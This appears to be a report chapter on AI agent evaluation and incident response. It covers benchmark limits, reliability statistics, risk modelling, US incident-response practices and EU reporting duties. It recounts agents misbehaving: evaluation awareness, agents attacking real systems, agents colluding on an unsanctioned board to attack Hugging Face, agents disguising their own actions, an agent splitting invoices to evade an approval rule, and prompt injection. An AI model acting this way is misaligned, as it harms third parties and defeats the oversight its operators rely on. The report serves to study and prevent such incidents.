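The same model can get very different scores with different scaffolds, the software around the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a scaffold adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both scores are correct, but each measures the model and scaffold together.

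The score an assessor should use depends on the claim. A company that wants to show its agent is reliable should test it with its own scaffold, because a score from a better one would overstate its reliability. A developer that wants to show its model is incapable of something dangerous should use the best scaffold available, since somebody else may later build one as good. An assessor who used only the standard set-up would have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra could not solve nearly a third of ARC-AGI-3.

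Safeguards can also differ between testing and actual use. Anthropic has software filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters' test results, however good, therefore did not apply to those chats. The manufacturer could make the same mistake by turning off the account-number check during a software update and forgetting to turn it back on.

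### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents get nearly everything right. A saturated benchmark can show that an agent has at least a certain level of ability, but it can't show the upper limit of that ability. Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March, and eight months later it was saturated, at least with the adapted set-up.

Claims that a model is safe because it can't do much are harder to support when tests don't find an upper limit on its abilities. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's own hardest software tasks, hoping to find such a limit quickly, but could not. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the trend in earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses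 it had noticed in the model, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. Those are reasonable grounds, but drawing a conclusion from them requires much more judgment than when a model fails a test.

Saturation also hides differences in reliability. In a month with 10,000 invoices, an agent that fails 1% of the time would make about 100 mistakes, while one that fails 0.1% of the time would make about 10. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the less reliable agent still has a 37% chance of a perfect score.

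### No failures in 300 trials

The IT department's 300 clean invoices don't mean that the agent never fails. If it fails on each invoice with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A failure rate above 1% would produce 300 trials without a failure less than one time in 20. A rate just under 1% remains plausible and would mean about 100 wrong payments a month. For a larger number *n* of trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at the same confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

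| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is a plausible bad case, not a best guess. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely would now expect about 1 payment in 302 to be wrong, or 33 a month. But the finance director asked whether the risk was low, and for that question the bound matters more than the expected rate.

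At one invoice every six seconds, the agent could process 30,000 test invoices in 50 hours. Finding 30,000 invoices that differ enough to count as separate trials is harder. If the department had only 30 different invoices and ran each one ten times, and the agent treated each one the same way every time, the 300 runs would count as only 30 trials. The upper bound would be 9.5%, or 950 invoices a month. The calculation also relies on future invoices resembling the tested ones, which is less likely when fraudsters choose invoices to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

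Ordinary testing cannot feasibly rule out a fault that has a one in 10,000 chance in any month of sending €20 million to a stranger, because the company would need 30,000 months (2,500 years) without the fault occurring. The company has to work out what could trigger such a fault, such as a slow bank interface, and deliberately create those conditions in tests.

An agent's failure rate may also be a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) reports on 25,400 sessions in which agents wrote software. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes, and the costliest 1% for 20%. Two statistical curves fitted these costs about equally well but predict very different worst cases. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the most expensive one would typically cost about $10,000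 on one curve and $760,000 on the other. A company could therefore halve its agent's failure rate and still lose more money than before, if the failures it removed were the cheap ones.

### Agents that recognise a test

The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same in the test as in service. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) covers a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a check on whether it acts as intended). An agent may consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. In the worst case, though, an agent would always behave well when it suspected a test. At the 96% rate, only 12 of 300 clean trials would then be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate in service would rise from 1% to 22%.

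The true effect must lie somewhere between none and this worst case, and there is little evidence about where. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding, from examining Mythos 5.2's internal workings, that in 43% of audit transcripts the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A tester could start by running each scenario with and without the details that give it away as a test, and comparing the results.

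An agent can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

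Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The invoice agent will see many strange invoices in use, and if it decided that one was a test, it might pay it, thinking no real money was involved.

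### From a failure rate to a risk

Even an accurate failure rate is not enough to estimate risk, because it leaves out how often the dangerous situation arises and how much harm a failure causes. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no cybersecurity benchmark at the time linked its scores to a specific threat, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack by itself. Risk modelling makes this link by breaking the route to harm into steps and estimating each one.

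For the invoice agent, suppose that 50 invoices a month contain a hidden instruction to pay a false account, that the agent obeys 2% of such instructions in a benchmark, that the check against the register misses one false number in ten, and that the average loss is €2,000. The expected loss is

50 × 0.02 × 0.1 × €2,000 = €200 a month.

Only the 2% attack success rate comes from the benchmark. When CAISI's specialists studied a particular model, they raised the success rate of attacks about sevenfold. A similar increase here, to 15%, would bring the expected loss to €1,500 a month. The company pays out €19 million a month and might still consider that loss low, in which case the error in the benchmark wouldn't change its decision. A calculation like this helps to show which benchmark errors would.

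*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to criminals who use AI. The researchers chose representative scenarios and described each with four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does. They used reports on past attacks to estimate these factors for a world with little or no AI. Then they chose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and estimated how much a given score would raise each factor.

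The estimates came from people and from language models. One specialist checked each of the original models without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Language models produced further estimates, and one expert checked them all for implausible values. That check should catch absurd numbers, but it could miss an estimate that is three times too high, because such an estimate may still look plausible.

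Disagreement of that size about each factor would make a single figure of little use without its range. Suppose the central estimate is €20,000 a month and each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be off by a factor of about 3^√4 = 9, which gives a range from €2,200 to €180,000. If the same optimism or pessimism affects every factor, the product could be off by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, which gives a range from about €250 to €1.6 million.

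Nuclear regulators also rely on expert estimates, so the practice is respectable, but they can check some of their components against decades of operating records. No such records exist for AI agents. For now, a risk model may be most useful for showing which step matters most. If criminals without AI nearly always get stuck navigating a victim's large codebase, testers should measure whether a model helps with that step.

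### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a much longer chain of reasoning. One part covers the risk that a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting could use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in ways that make later catastrophes more likely. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February. The rating covered the models it had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model.

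Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's checks. Several other claims depend on this one. Anthropic argues, for example, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, partly because its tests found none. The test results support this only if the model couldn't have hidden such misalignment. Anthropic also argues that it would probably stop most kinds of harm in time, since a misaligned model would make many attempts and monitoring would catch at least one. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

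Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

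It makes sense that capability was the part they accepted. To cause a catastrophe inside an AI company, a model would have to plan over a long period, carry out many difficult steps and avoid detection. If it can't do one of those things, its intentions hardly matter. Testers can also observe inability fairly directly, unless the model underperforms on purpose, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may have good intentions or may be hiding bad ones. The argument's weakness is that it covered only the models of July, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones. Monitoring may not compensate for this, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening.

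Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its evidence on the risk from models that automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do such research. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated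 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk was still low but that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can do little to check judgments like these. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that readers can form their own view. Publishing more would have helped with the withheld examples, which changed the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring but which nobody else can assess.

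### What benchmarks are good for

Most of these problems affect claims that an agent is safe. A benchmark provides much stronger evidence when the agent fails. In AISI's exercise, nine bad runs out of 43 were enough to show that the behaviour was common in that set-up. If the true rate had been 10%, nine or more bad runs would have occurred only about 2% of the time. By contrast, 300 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 0.9%.

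Benchmarks are also useful for comparing versions. If a faulty scorer adds five points to every agent's score, the difference between the old agent and the new one is still correct. The manufacturer could run the same invoices before and after each change of model, and delay the change if the score drops suddenly. Small improvements take more trials to detect, and the manufacturer would need about 2,300 separate trials of each version to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

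Such comparisons are unreliable if the new version is better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in versions of the hacking exercise, but that they disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is better training and the other is that the newer models recognised that they were being tested, and a falling failure rate is consistent with both.

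A benchmark can serve as an early warning without giving an exact probability of harm, as long as its scores change early enough to prompt a closer look before the harm occurs. A company can set a cautious threshold for investigating and accept some false alarms, since an unnecessary investigation is much less harmful than a missed danger. The main threat to this use is saturation, because a test that every new model passes no longer gives any warning.

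Developers also use AISI's test findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's factsheet on the institute's first report on AI trends. AISI's specialists look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the government's announcement of the report. That figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AISI's findings, and the specialists could still jailbreak every system they tested.

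The hacking exercise exposed a fault in the testing as well as in the model. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes work on stronger sandboxes and monitoring. From this and similar incidents, Anthropic found that its models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the company's earlier reports on its models had described both faults. Anthropic's tests had therefore detected the faults, but this did not prevent the models from attacking real systems.

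## Recording and investigating an agent incident

Even thorough tests miss some failures, so a company also has to learn from the ones that happen in use. Suppose a supplier tells the manufacturer that the invoice agent has paid it €1,860 twice. A clerk can request a refund in a few minutes. But to find out why the agent paid twice, and how many other suppliers it paid twice, the company needs records it was keeping before the supplier called.

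### The stages of a response

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices that divide the work into five stages. The practices focus on training and evaluation, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The last column of the table shows how the practices apply to the duplicate payment.

| Stage | Practices | The duplicate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Limit the agent's permissions; decide who can stop payments at night |
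| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Flag a repeated supplier, amount and invoice number; plant a duplicate to see whether the alarm works |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Copy the logs; suspend the agent's payment credential |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | Run the agent against a slow imitation of the bank's interface |
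| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Tell suppliers which payment to return; notify an authority if the law requires it; publish the cause |

The two practices under "Respond" can conflict. If the fault is still active, each minute of delay means about ten more duplicates, or €19,000. But switching off the server at once may erase whatever the scaffold held only in temporary memory, such as the list of transfers still awaiting the bank's answer. Suspending the credential at the bank stops the losses and preserves the evidence.

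The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should hear about the risks first. At the manufacturer, the finance director, rather than whoever is on duty in IT, would decide when the agent may pay suppliers again.

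Much of the work belongs in the first stage. At a NIST workshop in May, Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised companies to list the accounts and keys their agents use, trace the agents' data from end to end, and write down how the agents tend to fail. They should also decide in advance what they could isolate without halting production. If the manufacturer suspends the invoice agent, 476 invoices a day pile up, so somebody needs to know which suppliers would stop deliveries first. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published with the workshop programme, Saul warns that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans.

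More than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part in that workshop. NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. It also proposes updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. The division of responsibilities affects even a small incident like the duplicate payment, because the model's developer may hold the model's reasoning, while the manufacturer holds the scaffold's logs and the bank holds the record of transfers.

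Another set of slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. A company may need two versions of the same record, since an authority may need names and account numbers that other companies should not see.

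### Control incidents and near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

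The split invoices would be a control incident, because the agent asked for three smaller bills without being told to, and this bypassed the €5,000 approval rule. If the supplier had refused, the company would have had a near miss, which would be worth recording because the next supplier might agree.

An agent that leaks prices because of a hidden line in an invoice is a different case. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, since an attacker directed it, and so do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful because filtering what an agent reads can address injection but does nothing about an agent that crosses a limit by itself. The leak would still be a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. *800-61 and potential updates for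 AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists further roles that AI can have in an incident, such as deceiving people for an attacker or deceiving the attacker for a defender.

The duplicate payment is harder to classify. The agencies count the scaffold as part of the agent and give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, and nobody asked for the second transfer. But if the scaffold sent it because of a retry rule in the company's own code, the software ran as programmed. The company should open a record before classifying the payment, because the classification depends on a cause it has not yet found.

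Companies should also be careful about which definition they copy. The press release on the practices (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. Read literally, this would include prompt injections, which the full definition excludes, and exclude an agent that broke its limits inside a sealed test environment, which the full definition includes. Severity has no common definition yet. The practices include setting up severity scores in advance but list such scores as an area for future work, so two companies may score the same incident differently.

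### Finding the cause of a duplicate payment

Aviation investigators have long looked for a chain of causes running from an organisation's habits to a pilot's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to agents, using three kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | What it includes | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, the scaffold | Standing instructions, scaffold logs, system documents, change logs |
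| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | User prompts, material the agent read, tool versions, tool errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | Reasoning traces, the model's replies and actions |

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before acting. Traces, actions and timestamps can help investigators identify all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in what the agent did, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

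When a payment goes through twice, the manufacturer's investigator can begin by comparing how many transfers the model requested, how many requests the scaffold sent to the bank, and how many transfers the bank made. If each step has its own log, these counts show where the duplication occurred.

| Requested by the model | Sent by the scaffold | Made by the bank | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
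| 1 | 2 | 2 | The scaffold |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | The model and what it had read |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | The bank |

Suppose the counts are those in the first row. The tool records show that the bank took four seconds to reply that night, and the scaffold's log shows that the scaffold waited only two before retrying. According to the change log, an engineer had shortened the wait a week earlier, from ten seconds. The duplicate therefore required both a system factor (code that resends a payment without checking on the first) and a contextual factor (a slow bank). The company can fix its side by giving each payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once.

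If the model had requested the payment twice, the investigator would have to consider four cognitive errors. The model might have overlooked the first payment in its record (observation), mistaken a reminder for a new invoice (understanding), decided to resend a pending payment to meet the due date (decision-making), or planned to wait but called the payment tool anyway (execution). All four look identical on the bank statement, so the investigator needs the invoices, the agent's notes and the reasoning traces to tell them apart.

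The investigator may also want to reproduce the failure, which requires the same versions, settings and inputs. A scaffold failure is easy to reproduce, because ordinary code will usually make the same mistake if the bank responds as slowly as before. A model failure can be harder to reproduce, because the model's replies can vary between runs. If the model pays twice in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of 20 reruns will show the double payment.

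An outsider without the records usually can't take an investigation this far. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since repaired, let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's scaffold had neither filtered out the malicious email nor blocked the leak. They could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised that they were and followed them anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs, so outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft made the right one.

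### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

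OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although the first explanation was that they wanted to steal the benchmark's answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR understood, OpenAI had never built that check. Either motive could have explained the agents' actions, so the investigators needed their messages and reasoning to determine which was correct. The motive matters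 for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both nonprofits), spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, and they ran their own experiments. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs.

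In Ezell and colleagues' terms, METR had good evidence about context and cognitive errors but much less about system factors. It could show that agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and that many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. It could not trace this persistence to particular parts of their training, but training is an obvious thing to investigate because OpenAI itself called one of the models, an internal one, "highly persistent".

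The definition of a control incident is also harder to apply in this case because some agents took assignments from others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from a single coordinating agent, directly or through other agents. An investigator who examined only one of those nine might conclude that somebody had instructed it. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so the investigator can treat the group as the source and ask whether anyone outside it gave the instruction.

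### Visa applications on a live government site

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much less conspicuous failure, which Hoefer recounts. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

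The attack on Hugging Face was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. The visa applications were only a control incident, since the model used a public form and did not break into any system. A company that recorded only security breaches would have had no category for them.

The two cases also differ in how likely the victim was to raise the alarm. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, but a visa office has little reason to investigate 20 incomplete forms, so a developer can't rely on complaints to find such mistakes. The applications came three months apart, which suggests nobody had dealt with the cause in May.

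The probable causes include two contextual factors, the broken practice form and the agent's access to the live site. Another probable cause was a failure of understanding or decision-making, in which the agent treated the live form as a substitute for the practice one. Better instructions might have corrected that choice, but blocking the live site during the test would have prevented the applications whatever the model chose.

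### Gaps and errors in the evidence

Anthropic also disclosed that in July one of its models had given police in Philadelphia a false tip. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and that the police learned of the incident in early October. An incident record therefore needs separate dates for the event, its detection and the notice to those affected. Logs also need to be kept long enough to cover such delays. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, the July entries would have been lost before it detected the incident.

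To help protect privacy, Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs further investigation or when the agent does risky work such as making purchases. The incident report can contain a redacted version, with the complete logs available to investigators on request. Some developers agree to store no data by default for approved customers, which may make a full investigation impossible. Storage space is a weaker reason than privacy for deleting logs, because the invoice agent's 60,000 tool calls a month would fill only six gigabytes even at 100 kilobytes each.

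Complete logs can still be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its own actions, though all the cases METR found were small. An investigator should compare an agent's transcript with a record the agent cannot alter, such as the bank's list of transfers in the case of the invoice agent. METR also says its data omitted a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity.

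Attributing an action to a particular agent can be difficult. The agents on the message board chose their own names, and one called itself PHASEONE followed by a number. "PHASEONE" on its own usually referred to a second agent with a similar name, which organised much of the work, but until their third visit the investigators thought it meant the first phase of a project. A fixed identifier attached by the scaffold would have been more reliable than self-chosen names.

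Investigators should treat reasoning traces with similar caution. Traces are often the best evidence of why an agent acted, but Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. If the invoice agent's trace records that the first payment failed, but the tool log shows that it was pending, the investigator should rely on the tool log for the payment's status and treat the trace as one possible explanation of the error.

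The amount of material is another source of error. Reading the 70,000 messages at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks, not counting the very long transcripts. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Developers have the same difficulty monitoring their models. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers now rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch and restrain their models during tests. The October practices caution against relying on AI systems alone for this.

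### Investigators who need the company's permission

OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine and could remove any non-public information from the published account. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private report had more than 100. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings. Readers can judge the terms because METR disclosed them, but they cannot check what OpenAI withheld.

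Critics quoted by Johnson object that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small nonprofits, including METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Such firms know more about breaches and preserving evidence, but they may know less about why a model pursued a goal, which was the main question METR set out to answer. They also would not obviously be more independent, because they would need the company's permission for access and the company would normally pay them.

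Giving investigators better access would help more than changing who investigates. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Searching the training data is most likely to reveal the system factors missing from the Hugging Face investigation.

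Companies also have a legal reason to write less. A frank report may show what failed, who knew about it and when, which Hoefer points out is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. The manufacturer's engineer may hesitate to write "I shortened the waiting time and didn't test it" if a supplier's lawyer might read it, but if the report leaves this out, the next engineer may make the same change.

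### What affected third parties get

The US practices provide for victims in at least two places, although Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims "dangerously exposed". One of the ten practices is entirely about coordinating with affected parties. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to create channels for affected third parties to report incidents and send information. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face if it had known whose agents were attacking it.

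The complaint is more convincing about who has to act. The practices are voluntary and address the organisation that runs the agent, so they help a victim only if that organisation follows them and notices that its agent has done something wrong. OpenAI took at least a week to notice, and Anthropic took about two months to discover the false police tip.

Potential victims can make some preparations themselves. In a self-check, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company would owe its own customers. The manufacturer could add to its plan emergency contacts for its software vendors and for the providers of its suppliers' billing agents. It should first ask the vendor to preserve its logs, because these may be the only record of why the agent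 acted.

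## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and when

If the invoice agent pays a supplier €1,860 twice, the manufacturer has to ask the supplier for the money back, but it doesn't have to tell a government. None of the main AI laws with incident-reporting duties covers the duplicate payment, and most would not cover the overnight loss of €20 million either, because they apply to particular kinds of AI and mostly to severe harm.

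| Rule | Trigger | Near misses | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | No | Provider, sometimes deployer | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026 on paper; the high-risk rules follow in 2027 and 2028 |
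| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | No | Model developer | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Only certain deception | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
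| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
| OECD common reporting framework | AI incident that leads to harm | No | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it | None | Published in 2025; voluntary |

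In the three states, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police.

### The EU's two duties

Article 73 concerns high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the member state where it happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the Act's definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

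- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The 15-, 10- and 2-day deadlines are the latest it can report, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

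The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. If this rule applied to the manufacturer, the company could still ask the bank to suspend the agent's credential at once, but its engineers would have to notify the authority before experimenting with the faulty retry code.

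Under the Commission's draft guidance, the duty to report passes to the deployer if the provider can't be reached within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). This would apply to a company whose agent vendor has gone out of business.

Article 73's reporting duty already applies on paper, but it probably has no systems to apply to until December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new dates as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants and on 2 August 2028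 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Even then, Article 73 may not reach some older systems, because a system already on the market in December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If one company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office, instead of a national authority, supervises that company and receives its reports.

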